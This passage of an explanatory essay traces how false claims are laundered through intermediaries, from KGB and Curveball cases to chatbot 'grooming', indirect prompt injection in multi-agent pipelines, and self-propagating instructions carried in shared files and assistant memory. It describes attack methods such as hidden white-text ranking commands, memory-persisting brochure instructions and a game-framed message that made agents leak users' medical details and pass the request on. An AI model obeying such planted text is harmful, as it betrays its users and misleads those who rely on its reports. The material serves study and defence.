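A useful intermediary needs credibility with the intended audience and a way to reach it. Historical cases suggest that having their own motive for repeating the claim matters at least as much. Someone paid to repeat a claim may stop when the payments stop, and can later confess. Someone who believes the claim, or whose career benefits from it, will defend it against critics and look for new evidence without prompting.

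The claim also has to suit the intermediary. Ladislav Bittman, a former deputy chief of the Czechoslovak disinformation department, said that disinformation must "at least partially correspond to reality or generally accepted views". The historian Thomas Boghardt quotes him in a 2009 article in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* about how Soviet and East German intelligence persuaded people around the world that the United States had created AIDS.

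### The KGB's story about AIDS

On 17 July 1983, *Patriot*, a small Indian newspaper that the KGB had helped to set up, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from an American scientist, that blamed AIDS on the Pentagon's biological weapons research. Much of the letter was true, since the United States had developed germ weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland during the early Cold War. Scientists didn't yet know where AIDS had come from, so there was no well-established alternative explanation. Even so, no other outlet picked up the letter at the time, not even in the Soviet Union.

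Two years later, the KGB tried again, asking Bulgarian state security for help in a telegram of 7 September 1985. The historian Christopher Nehring found the telegram, and he and Douglas Selvage discuss it in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*. The KGB told the Bulgarians that newspapers in developing countries, "in particular India", had already reported facts pointing to the Pentagon. Those claims came from the *Patriot* letter, which the KGB had almost certainly written, so it was citing its own planted story as outside evidence even to an ally.

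The table shows how the story then moved from outlet to outlet, and who a reader at each stage would have thought the source was.

| Date | Where the claim appeared | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|
| July 1983 | *Patriot*, India | An anonymous American scientist |
| October 1985 | *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, Soviet Union | *Patriot* |
| September 1986 | A pamphlet at a summit in Harare, Zimbabwe | Jakob Segal, an East German biophysicist |
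| February 1987 | *tageszeitung*, West Germany | Segal, in an interview with the author Stefan Heym |
| Mid-1987 | A novel by Johannes Mario Simmel | Heym's interview with Segal |

Segal was the most valuable intermediary. He had credibility as a retired professor, and as a German he could address West Germans without an interpreter. He was also a committed communist who came to believe the theory passionately. When the Soviet Union's leading AIDS expert reported a case that contradicted it, Segal accused him of lying. Segal's pamphlet circulated at a summit of more than 100 countries, and his claims later appeared in the press of 25 African countries.

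Simmel, a best-selling Austrian novelist, became involved by chance. East German intelligence recorded a telephone call that mentioned his plan for a book about biological weapons, and anonymously sent him material on Segal's theory. He wanted a good story and used the material. By late 1987, the theory had appeared in more than 200 periodicals in 80 countries.

Segal wanted official support for the theory, but Kurt Hager, the chief ideologue of East Germany's ruling party, decided that official publications should not print it. Boghardt points out that this made Segal look independent. One Western academic took the East German press's silence as a sign that propagandists were probably not involved.

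Historians disagree about how much the services steered Segal. Boghardt thinks somebody probably gave him the "evidence" in a private meeting. Selvage and Nehring leave the question open, because Segal always said he began his research on his own in the summer of 1985 and about 90% of the East German foreign intelligence files have disappeared. They add that he probably knew or could have guessed that some of his contacts worked for the Stasi, the East German security ministry, so he may have been only partly unwitting. Geissler and Sprinkle, in *Disinformation squared*, credit the KGB and Segal, rather than the Stasi, with the story's success. If Segal did start alone, the services only had to find a believer and give him a larger audience, which is easier than persuading someone and leaves less evidence.

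In 1992 the head of Russian foreign intelligence confirmed the KGB's role, but the story still circulates. Selvage and Nehring cite research in the United States and South Africa that links belief in AIDS conspiracy theories to riskier sex, missed treatment and not getting tested for HIV. That research doesn't prove that the theories caused the behaviour.

### Curveball and the forged Niger papers

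A false claim can spread through a government in much the same way without a foreign service planning it. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. According to the *Case Study* from the WMD Commission, which led the official inquiry into the failure, this conclusion was based almost entirely on the made-up account of one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball.

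Curveball's claims reached the United Nations in five steps. He told his story to a foreign intelligence service, which passed it to the Pentagon's human intelligence service. Between January 2000 and September 2001, that service sent almost 100 reports from him to analysts across the government. The analysts put his claims into assessments for policymakers, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claims to the United Nations in February 2003.

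Nobody along the way established whether Curveball was reliable. The Pentagon service considered itself a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts. The analysts could judge whether his story was plausible, and they found it plausible because it was detailed and matched what they already believed. When satellite images showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took, some analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive them.

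The claim also lost its hedges, as the library article did in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains of AI models. In December 2000, an intelligence report attributed it to "a single source" and warned that the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2001, analysts were writing that Iraq continued to produce at least three biological agents. In September 2002, the director of the CIA told senators "we know" that Iraq could make such agents in mobile units. The next month, the agencies jointly stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

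Much of the apparent confirmation was circular reporting. The commission observed that frequent reports on one topic seem to confirm each other even when they all come from the same source. After the invasion, American forces found two trailers that the CIA took for mobile weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs of the trailers and picked out parts he said resembled those he had described. The trailers seemed to support his story, but he was helping to identify them. Investigators later concluded that they were almost certainly for producing hydrogen.

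Three other informants had each provided one report about mobile facilities, which made Curveball's claims seem better supported. One later withdrew his account. Another had come through an Iraqi exile group, and the Pentagon service had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. But the service never recalled his report, and analysts were using it again by July. People who repeat a claim may not see a correction that was issued separately.

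Circular reporting can also cross borders. Forged papers described a deal for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. The CIA received reports of the deal from a foreign service on 15 October 2001 and 5 February 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. The second report included the supposed exact text of the agreement, so it seemed to corroborate the first. The CIA eventually concluded that the service's reports came from the forgeries. France had based its initial assessment on the same papers, according to a Senate report quoted by Talking Points Memo. An American official who heard that two allied services suspected such a deal would have had good reason to take it seriously.

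Some reports on the subject did not come from the forgeries. Britain maintained that it had other sources, and a British inquiry accepted this. But American officials would have learned more from a quick look at the papers than from another ally's agreement. One of the papers dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency immediately recognised the papers as forged, though American officials had already had them for months.

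These mistakes are more like those of West Midlands Police than the AIDS campaign was. Officers and analysts passed on claims that suited an existing view, and each assumed that somebody else had checked them. Curveball lied and somebody forged the Niger papers, but neither needed a network of agents inside the American government, because its ordinary procedures already put several people between a source and the final reader.

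### Peace Data and the freelance journalists

In 2020, a new non-profit news site called Peace Data offered freelance journalists up to $250 per article. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that had interfered in the 2016 American election, had invented the site's editors and given them AI-generated portraits. *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine* (Wanless and Walters, 2020) recounts that more than twenty journalists, including Laura Walters, learned this on 1 September, after Facebook and Twitter announced that they had removed the operation's accounts.

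The chain had three hops. The agency instructed the supposed editors, who commissioned the journalists, who wrote for readers. The journalists had their own motives. One had lost a hospitality job in the pandemic and wanted to build a portfolio, and another hoped her first article would lead to a full-time position. They were credible because they were real people writing about their own countries.

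Unlike the officials who repeated Curveball's claims, these journalists knew where the words came from, because they had written them. But they didn't know that the site's purpose was to turn left-wing American voters away from Joe Biden. It pursued this mainly through the choice of topics to commission, such as war, corruption and abuse of power, though the editors also encouraged some writers to change their angle. Every sentence in an article could therefore be accurate and sincere.

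The operation had little reach. About 14,000 people followed at least one of its accounts. Of 323 articles that researchers analysed, 96% received fewer than a hundred shares on social media, and 66% fewer than ten. One well-known journalist might have been more useful to the agency than all twenty freelancers, who were inexperienced and could give the site credibility but not a large audience. The editors seem to have understood this limit, because they asked writers to share their articles and to persuade mainstream outlets to republish them.

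### A propaganda site that adopted a language model

A later Russian operation used AI instead of hiring writers. Its site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet, with fictional journalists and articles taken from other publications. It helped launder more than a dozen invented stories, most of them about corruption in Ukraine. One was that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated it. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023.

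*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines what changed when the site began using AI on about 20 September 2023. Before then, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from sources that already shared their slant. Afterwards, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The evidence includes published articles that accidentally contained the model's instructions. One contained a note that the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump, as the instructions required. The operators also used the model to score articles for importance, presumably to help them choose which to use.

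With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busiest earlier period. It also covered a wider range of subjects. To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers considerably more likely to agree with the main claims. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible.

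The operators may have made other changes at the same time, so AI may not explain the whole increase in output. AI's role in the laundering was also indirect. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten articles served mainly as a backdrop to make DC Weekly look like a real news site, while the invented stories were "carefully crafted". The experiment therefore shows that AI could produce a convincing backdrop cheaply, but not that a larger backdrop helped the yacht story spread.

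AI's main attraction may still be its low cost. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in Taiwan and India who create or counter propaganda, and identified efficiency in *Generative Propaganda* as a more important concern than deceptive fake videos. After DC Weekly was exposed, its operators quickly set up several similar sites, which would have been harder if each had needed its own staff.

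### Planting claims for chatbots to repeat

An operation can also try to use a chatbot as its intermediary. A developer may include planted text in the model's training data, or the chatbot may find the text through a web search while answering. In either case the text needs no hidden instructions, because the chatbot only has to repeat a claim.

The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, about 150 websites run from Moscow that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. NewsGuard concluded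 that the network was operating by aiming at chatbots "rather than by targeting human readers", as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Researchers call this tactic *LLM grooming*, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network much less often. In April 2025, the study tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts about the network's claims, repeating each several times in Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four used such a link to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, but about a third presented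 the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which could make it look respectable.

Nearly all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers therefore blame *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever else exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false. The 33% and 5% figures therefore measure different things.

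The two explanations are also more compatible than they sound. A data void can explain why a chatbot cites a Pravda article, but not why the article exists. Five of the 13 prompts closely followed claims too obscure for anyone to have publicly debunked, so most of the available material on them came from the network. Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody can create a data void deliberately, and an article in Riddle, a journal on Russian affairs, argues that their findings don't contradict NewsGuard's. The KGB benefited from a similar void in 1983, when nobody could yet explain where AIDS had come from.

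Their results do cast doubt on the idea that millions of articles can change what chatbots answer about well-covered subjects, so someone who asks a general question about the war in Ukraine is at fairly low risk. A researcher or intelligence analyst is at more risk because the job involves asking narrow questions about little-known people and places. The West Midlands manager's question about Maccabi's last visit was one of these. Copilot made up an answer, but it could as easily have repeated planted text.

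Links to Pravda sites are an incomplete measure of the network's influence. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims, but Copilot gave almost all of the answers that linked to Pravda sites. Gemini may have learned the claims from Pravda articles, from other Russian sources or from people who had repeated them, and researchers can't tell which from its answers alone.

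Some voids seem to close over time. In an informal retest of NewsGuard's questions, described in a November 2025 article from the University of Technology Sydney (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the false claims, including one that Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, and linked to fact-checkers. Publicity about a claim probably leads journalists to debunk it, which gives chatbots better sources to cite. If so, repeating an old audit will make chatbots look safer than they are on claims that nobody has noticed yet. Newer models have also replaced those tested by NewsGuard and by Alyukov and colleagues, so neither figure is a good estimate for today's chatbots.

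Some planted stories reach chatbots without anybody aiming them there. An article in Lawfare distinguishes deliberate grooming of chatbots from stories that propagandists spread so widely for human readers that they eventually turn up in search results. A user who gets a planted story from a chatbot can't tell which way it got there. The audits measured whether planted claims got from websites into chatbots' answers, but didn't follow users to see whether they repeated them, so how far the claims travel afterwards is unknown.

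### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI's error and a laundered claim look much the same to the person at the end of a chain. The director who reads about the footbridge gets a claim from a trusted colleague without the information needed to judge it, as did the official who read about Curveball's trailers.

Intelligence operations differ from the AI case at the source, because an intelligence service chooses its claims and intermediaries and adjusts to what happens. According to a defector quoted by Boghardt, headquarters rejected most proposals for such operations at the first stage. After the *Patriot* letter failed, the KGB waited until AIDS had become a worldwide concern and brought in an ally. It later added a claim that the virus was a weapon against black people, which made the story more powerful in Africa. In the AI case, nobody planned for the invented West Ham match to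 reach Birmingham's advisory group, and nobody would have tried again if the intelligence manager had left it out of his email.

When nobody plans which AI claims get passed on, the people who use AI select them, often keeping those that fit their existing view. The claims they pass on may therefore suit an institution's beliefs as well as if somebody had designed them to. A good fit does not show that a foreign government or the model had a hidden purpose.

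The usual signs of a coordinated campaign can mislead investigators. Carrasco Rodríguez looks for articles that appear at about the same time, have a similar structure or cite each other. Strangers who give the same news to the same AI assistant could easily produce articles with similar timing and structure. An investigator would need other evidence, such as shared ownership or payments, to tell a campaign from unconnected people using the same assistant.

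AI also operates on a different scale. A KGB defector reported that the service planted 5,510 stories in Indian newspapers in 1975, about fifteen a day, and somebody had to prepare and place each one. If the hundreds of millions of people who use AI systems repeat even a tiny share of the errors those systems give them, they could spread far more false claims than any intelligence service has planted, although most would be trivial and few would support the same view.

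The Pravda network, if it is aiming at chatbots, falls between these two cases. Its operators choose the claims, but the people who pass them on are whoever happens to ask a chatbot a relevant question. The operators reach more people this way, but without the control the KGB had when it promoted Segal.

A model that pursued its own aim through its users would face a similar limitation if it saw only one conversation at a time. It couldn't learn whether its claim reached a memo, who read the memo or why the claim failed, so it couldn't adjust as the KGB did. An AI agent with long-term memory and access to its users' email could learn these things and adjust.

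## How hidden instructions travel through chains of AI agents

The Pravda network's articles contain claims that chatbots may repeat. In indirect prompt injection, the planted text contains instructions, which an *agent* (a model that can use tools such as a search engine or an email account) can act on as well as repeat. When several agents divide a job, most never read the page that the instructions came from.

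### A pipeline with one bad page

Suppose a county wants a non-slip coating for its footbridges, and a manager asks a pipeline of three AI agents for advice. The first agent searches the web and takes notes, the second compares the products in the notes, and the third writes a report. On its product page, one manufacturer has hidden an instruction for AI systems to rank its coating first, written in white text on a white background. The coating is safe but slightly overpriced, so the county would lose only a little money by buying it.

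The table shows what has to go wrong at each step for the instruction to travel further, and for its effect to do so.

| Step | For the instruction to continue | For its effect to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to retrieving agent | The agent copies the line into its notes | The agent obeys the line and leaves out rivals' better test results |
| Retrieving agent to analysing agent | No filter removes the line, and the agent copies it again | The agent relies on the notes without opening the sources |
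| Analysing agent to writing agent | The agent includes the line in the draft | The agent has nothing to check the ranking against |
| Writing agent to manager | The manager overlooks a strange line in the report | The manager doesn't compare the report with the test results |
| Manager to director | The director overlooks it too | The director trusts the manager's judgement |

The line will probably disappear early, because an agent can obey it without repeating it. The analysing agent then receives ordinary-looking notes that favour one coating. A filter that searches for hidden commands would not flag them.

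A hidden instruction also spreads more easily when later agents rely on the first agent's notes, because it only has to fool the first. Suppose each of three agents obeys such an instruction one time in ten. The attack then succeeds one time in ten, rather than the one in a thousand expected if it had to fool all three and their mistakes were independent.

An agent can also pass on a hidden instruction without following it. If the retrieving agent ignores the instruction but copies the whole page into its notes, the analysing agent receives it from another agent rather than from an unfamiliar website, and may still follow it.

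Planted instructions can take such routes in widely used products. In *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), researchers attacked two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, during long tasks. They got 1,270 planned attacks to work at least once. In 1,259 of these, the attack took several steps and the agent still completed the user's task. The planted content passed through files, the agents' memory and work they had delegated to other agents. These counts aren't success rates, because the researchers gave some attacks more attempts than others.

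### Why models obey text they were only meant to read

Developers can mark where a web page begins and train a model to ignore commands inside it, but the model still receives everything as one sequence of text and has to infer which commands to follow. It can't ignore every command on a page, because users often want it to follow some, such as the steps in a manual.

Models differ widely in how well they resist hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. The attackers could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which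 action to cause, so a real attacker would find each attempt harder.

Newer models resist hidden instructions better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attack worked against Claude Opus 5 in 129 tests with a web browser. In a more general test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. OpenAI has acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved.

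The best available model would therefore probably ignore the coating manufacturer's line. But a pipeline is only as resistant as the weakest model that reads outside material, and the pipeline's owner may have chosen a cheap model for that job because there is so much to read.

### The confused deputy

The second weakness is how agents treat each other. In 1988, computer scientist Norm Hardy described the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with little authority gets a program with more authority to misuse that authority on its behalf. The second program has permission for what it does, so checking its permissions doesn't reveal the misuse.

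Agents in a pipeline are constantly in this position, because they normally get their instructions from other agents' messages. If the retrieving agent's notes include a request to rank one coating first, the analysing agent can't easily tell whether the request came from the manager, the retrieving agent or a web page.

A model can get better at resisting hidden instructions without becoming more sceptical of claims of permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection. But the model accepts authorisation claims it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

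### Fourteen routes and four defences

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured both weaknesses in a six-agent system that analysed companies' financial filings. An *orchestrator* assigned the work and combined the results, while the other agents retrieved documents, ran calculations, analysed data, checked regulatory compliance and wrote the output. The researchers made 50 attempts on each of 14 attack routes and counted an attempt as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role.

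Three of the 14 attack routes went through the user's own input and worked 19% of the time. Four used documents or tool results and had the highest success rate, 43%. Another four used messages between agents (31%), and three interfered with how the orchestrator assigned tasks, combined results or ended the job (28%). Across all the routes, attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, even though each agent had instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

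The researchers then added four defences outside the models, where an attacker can't simply talk them out of working.

| Defence | Clearest reduction in successful attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | Between agents: 31% to 2.8% | 3 milliseconds per message |
| Checks on everything entering or leaving an agent | Documents and tools: 43% to 9.5% | 12 milliseconds per message and a 2.3% false-alarm rate |
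| Tools limited by role | Orchestrator: 28% to 16% | No delay |
| Monitoring of message traffic | Orchestrator: 28% to 4.5% | No direct delay, as it runs in the background |

Each message carries a signature, which is a code that shows which agent sent it, and a record of the task and the agents behind it. Agents set aside unsigned messages. Other checks reject messages that have the wrong format, are too long or look like commands instead of data. Limits on tools prevent an agent that retrieves documents from running code, even if someone persuades it to try, but somebody has to decide in advance which tools each role needs. A monitor flags departures from the usual pattern of which agents write to each other.

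Paul and Nandy report that attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time with all four defences in place. Their results for the four groups of routes average about 3.2% when weighted the same way as the original 31.2%, but the improvement is large either way. The defences caused a delay of 225 milliseconds on a job that took 4.8 seconds.

These rates aren't a good estimate for current systems. The three models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and the researchers reported the highest of the three models' rates for each route. But their attacks didn't adapt to the defences, and they cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

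The defences would also protect the county unevenly. The checks might catch the manufacturer's hidden instruction as the page comes in. But if they miss it, the retrieving agent will sign its biased notes as usual, use only permitted tools and send the notes to the usual agent. Only the record attached to the notes might then help, by showing that they draw on a manufacturer's website.

### Containing an agent that somebody has fooled

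Designers can also assume that attackers will fool some agents, and limit what those agents can do. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that reviewed each task, and an executor that could change a database of 1,000 email records. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe.

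In one attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a program that forged an approval for every task. Without further protection, the executor carried out every unsafe action. The researchers then made the executor require a signed approval for the specific task and check the action against a separate list of permitted actions. With these protections, it carried out no unsafe actions, even though the validator still approved everything.

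The list was essential because signatures alone stopped no attacks when the attacker had the signing key. A signature proves who sent a request but not whether the action is allowed. The list worked because the check never used the retrieved documents, so nothing in them could influence its result.

In the other attack, a retrieved document falsely stated that somebody had already approved the task. The validator treated this claim as suspicious and never approved an unsafe task. But it also blocked 49% of legitimate tasks, so a failed attack could still make the system much less useful. Adding an agent that removed false claims of approval cut the share of legitimate tasks blocked to 7%. The validator then approved 4.2% of unsafe tasks, but the list stopped all of them. The false claims were conspicuous and the researchers tested only one model, so subtler attacks might be harder to remove.

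This kind of containment works for actions that a rule can specify, such as deleting a record. It can't prevent a biased recommendation, because the county's pipeline has permission to recommend coatings. The manager has the authority to buy one, so a biased report can make the manager the confused deputy.

### Attacks in a network of agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each working for a person, exchanged messages, posted on a forum and traded goods. In one attack, an agent received a single message with instructions, framed as a game, to disclose its user's private data and pass the same request on. All six agents in the test group complied. Because each agent repeated the request, the message returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents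 reached their usage limits.

In another attack, an agent reworded the instruction but kept its purpose. The attacker gave the agent a friendly pretext for asking about another agent's user. The first agent then wrote its own request, which was longer and more convincing than the attacker's. In five messages it obtained details such as the user's medical schedule and emergency contact, which it sent to the attacker. The second agent never received anything that mentioned the attacker, so searching its messages for the attacker's words would have been useless.

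A third attack exploited agents' attempts to be careful. Three accounts controlled by one attacker wrote to agents about an invented audit, and each said the other two could confirm it. Many agents complied, but one refused and wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". The director who receives three memos based on one AI summary also sees agreement between sources that are not independent, though in that case nobody has arranged it.

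In some of these attacks, agents forwarded fake security alerts to their own users, who had never had any contact with the attacker.

Microsoft contrasts these results with an earlier test in a simulated market. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injected instructions in that market, while even models such as GPT-5 struggled in the network. The models and attacks differed, so the comparison only suggests that networks are harder to defend. The network report also consists of case studies and gives no overall success rates.

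Defensive habits spread through the network too. After the attacks prompted a discussion, one agent wrote a popular post about privacy, and others later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. Rather than rely on this happening by itself, Microsoft Research recommends limiting how many times agents can pass a message on, recording which agent told what to whom, and training models to treat other agents' messages as untrusted.

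### When only the effect survives

A hidden instruction can change a judgement without leaving any other trace. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested this by hiding instructions in scientific papers that AI systems were reviewing. Several models gave the papers higher scores and criticised them less, though the GPT-5 family was much more resistant. A journal editor would see only a favourable review, much as a reader of the verdicts in the Taiwan recall study would find few signs of the comments behind them.

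An attacker may be able to mislead AI agents without giving any command, by planting a false judgement in a record they read. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) describes a defence against this for groups of medical AI agents. The defence separates interpretations from the rest of a patient's record and, if one looks suspicious, asks a model whether the other evidence supports it. This last check rejected 87% of the planted judgements that reached it.

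The separation prevents a form of circular reporting. Without it, the planted text counted as evidence for itself, and attacks presented as an expert consensus succeeded in 33–40% of cases instead of 10%. When nobody had tampered with the record, the defence changed only 0.2% of correct answers. But it can remove a true note that the rest of the record doesn't support. An agent comparing coatings could similarly check each manufacturer's claims against tests by somebody else.

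Earlier context may affect how an agent researches an unrelated subject. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, web research tasks such as finding ways to quit smoking. Just before the task, they inserted either neutral text or text stating that the agent believed or disbelieved a claim about something else, such as online privacy. They ran each version 250 times.

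Agents with the inserted belief made 26.9% fewer searches than those with neutral text (3.2 on average instead of 4.3) and used 16.9% fewer pages as sources (4.4 instead of 5.3). The number of different websites hardly changed. Agents with the inserted disbelief behaved much like the neutral ones. This is hard to explain, because rejecting a claim also means taking a position on it.

The researchers' main experiment had the opposite result. They argued for a belief in conversation with the agents before the task, instead of inserting it. These agents made more searches than agents given a neutral conversation (3.1 instead of 2.5) and visited more pages (5.2 instead of 4.2), whether or not they had changed their stated view. Behaviour also varied widely from run to run. The experiments therefore support the conclusion that earlier text can change how much an agent reads, but they don't show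 that beliefs generally make agents less thorough.

An attacker would struggle to exploit an effect whose direction is so unpredictable. The effect still matters to the manager, who can't tell from a fluent report whether the agent read four pages or five, or what it read before starting.

### What the approver sees

Many organisations would ask a person to approve the pipeline's work before anyone acts on it. In the coating example, the manager would receive a tidy report with a ranking and plausible reasons. The report wouldn't contain the hidden line or the test results that the retrieving agent left out. The manager can judge whether the argument makes sense, but it probably does, because the writing agent argued sensibly from what it received.

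Attackers can also try to hide the attack from the user. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply hid what had happened. In one scenario, text in a marketing email could make an agent mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. Every sentence in the summary could still be true. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a record of the agent's actions might reveal the attack, but such records are usually too long and complex for people to inspect.

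People rarely notice such attacks even when they work with the agent themselves. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete three everyday or professional tasks each, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had compromised. When the only warning came at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. Only 2.7% correctly identified an attack.

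Technical expertise didn't help. With only the notice at the start, 6.8% of people with advanced technical skills noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others, a difference that could be chance. Li and colleagues think specialists examined the quality of the agent's work and took the process behind it for granted. Knowing a task was dangerous didn't help much either. Participants rated errors in a medical report as the most serious, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on it.

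The participants were paid volunteers with no patient or employer to answer to, so professionals might be more careful. But the participants could question the agent and open the original documents, whereas a manager at the end of a pipeline may have only the report.

Professional reviewers can miss planted faults too. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) cites a demonstration by the security firm Trail of Bits in which an injected instruction made Copilot add a *backdoor*, a hidden way into a program, that could pass human code review. Asking for more approvals could make this worse, since people pay less attention when they have more to approve. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulates human approval as one of its defences, but cautions that real reviewers may approve things without examining them and that security analysts report burnout from checking alarms.

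Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt people's work and make checking easy. For the coating report, the pipeline could show each product's independent test results beside the ranking and list the pages that the retrieving agent opened but didn't use. It could also label data that came from outside, to show how much of the ranking rests on a manufacturer's own website. The manager could then check the evidence as well as the text before approving the report. If the manager checks only the text, the director receives the same biased ranking, and the manager's approval gives the director more reason to trust it than the manager had.

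## How people carry instructions from one AI assistant to another

The agents in the coating pipeline could pass an instruction along because somebody had connected them. Assistants belonging to different people usually aren't connected, but their users exchange files, and those files can carry instructions.

Suppose the coating manufacturer hides an instruction in a brochure for AI assistants to remember that the county prefers this coating, and to include both the preference and the instruction in whatever they write later. The manager asks an assistant to summarise the brochure. Many assistants have a *memory*, a file of notes that they load at the start of each new conversation, and this one saves the instruction there. A week later the manager asks for a maintenance schedule, and the assistant adds a paragraph containing the preference and the instruction. The manager sends the schedule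 to a district engineer, who asks a different assistant to turn it into a work plan. The second assistant saves the paragraph in its own memory and starts adding the same content to what it writes for the engineer.

Nobody in this chain knowingly forwards anything suspicious. The engineer has never seen the brochure and has no reason to distrust a colleague's schedule. But the instruction stops spreading if an assistant doesn't save it or leaves it out of the next document, so spreading an instruction this way is harder than making one agent misbehave once.

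### Simulated workplaces and households

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) tested whether such a cycle can keep going. The researchers built 36 small simulated worlds, half workplaces, such as a customer support team, and half private settings, such as a household. Each had 3 to 12 people with one assistant each. Over 10 to 20 rounds, the people asked their assistants to read, write or edit files, some of which came from other people. The assistants couldn't message each other or see each other's memories. At the start, one file contained the attack.

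For each model, the researchers developed the attack in 12 practice worlds, then kept its general instructions unchanged while testing it on new worlds and goals. The goals ranged from writing a false note that Coca-Cola is the user's preferred drink to repeatedly running an attacker's software.

The main version of the attack relied on an outside service that the attacker controlled. An infected assistant sent each new file to the service, which put a complete copy of the attack back into the file. The assistant therefore had to preserve only the goal and a short instruction to keep using the service.

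The table shows the results for this version. An assistant counts as infected if it has saved the planted goal, and the first assistant infected is hop one.

| Model | Assistants infected, small worlds | Runs reaching hop two | Runs reaching hop four | Assistants infected, large worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 90–100% |
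| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 90–100% |

The large worlds had 30 people, up to 60 rounds and three planted files instead of one. The longest chains there had eight hops. The researchers ran each model only once in each of three large worlds, so the ranges for those worlds are rough. Many chains in the small worlds were still going when the simulation ended, so the figures for hop four probably understate how far the attack could travel.

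Harmful goals spread less well. When the researchers used only goals that threatened security, the share of Luna's runs that reached hop four fell from 24% to 8%. Luna was also the hardest model to attack. Finding a working attack cost about $199 in calls to the model, compared with $1.71 for GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers gave up on another model, Grok 4.6, after spending $59, but they don't regard this as evidence that it is immune.

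### Where the chains broke

More chains broke when an infected assistant wrote a new file than when an assistant read an infected file or kept the goal in memory. Only 69% of new files from infected assistants repeated the goal, so many clean assistants never came across it. Assistants that read an infected file usually picked up the goal, from 69% of the time for Luna to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Once an assistant had saved the goal, the researchers found no measurable loss over the next 15 rounds.

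A few files and assistants accounted for most of the spread. In the large worlds, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific 20% accounted for 69% of the spread. One file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 rounds. A maintenance schedule on a shared drive could also spread instructions this way, since new people keep opening it long after its author has forgotten it.

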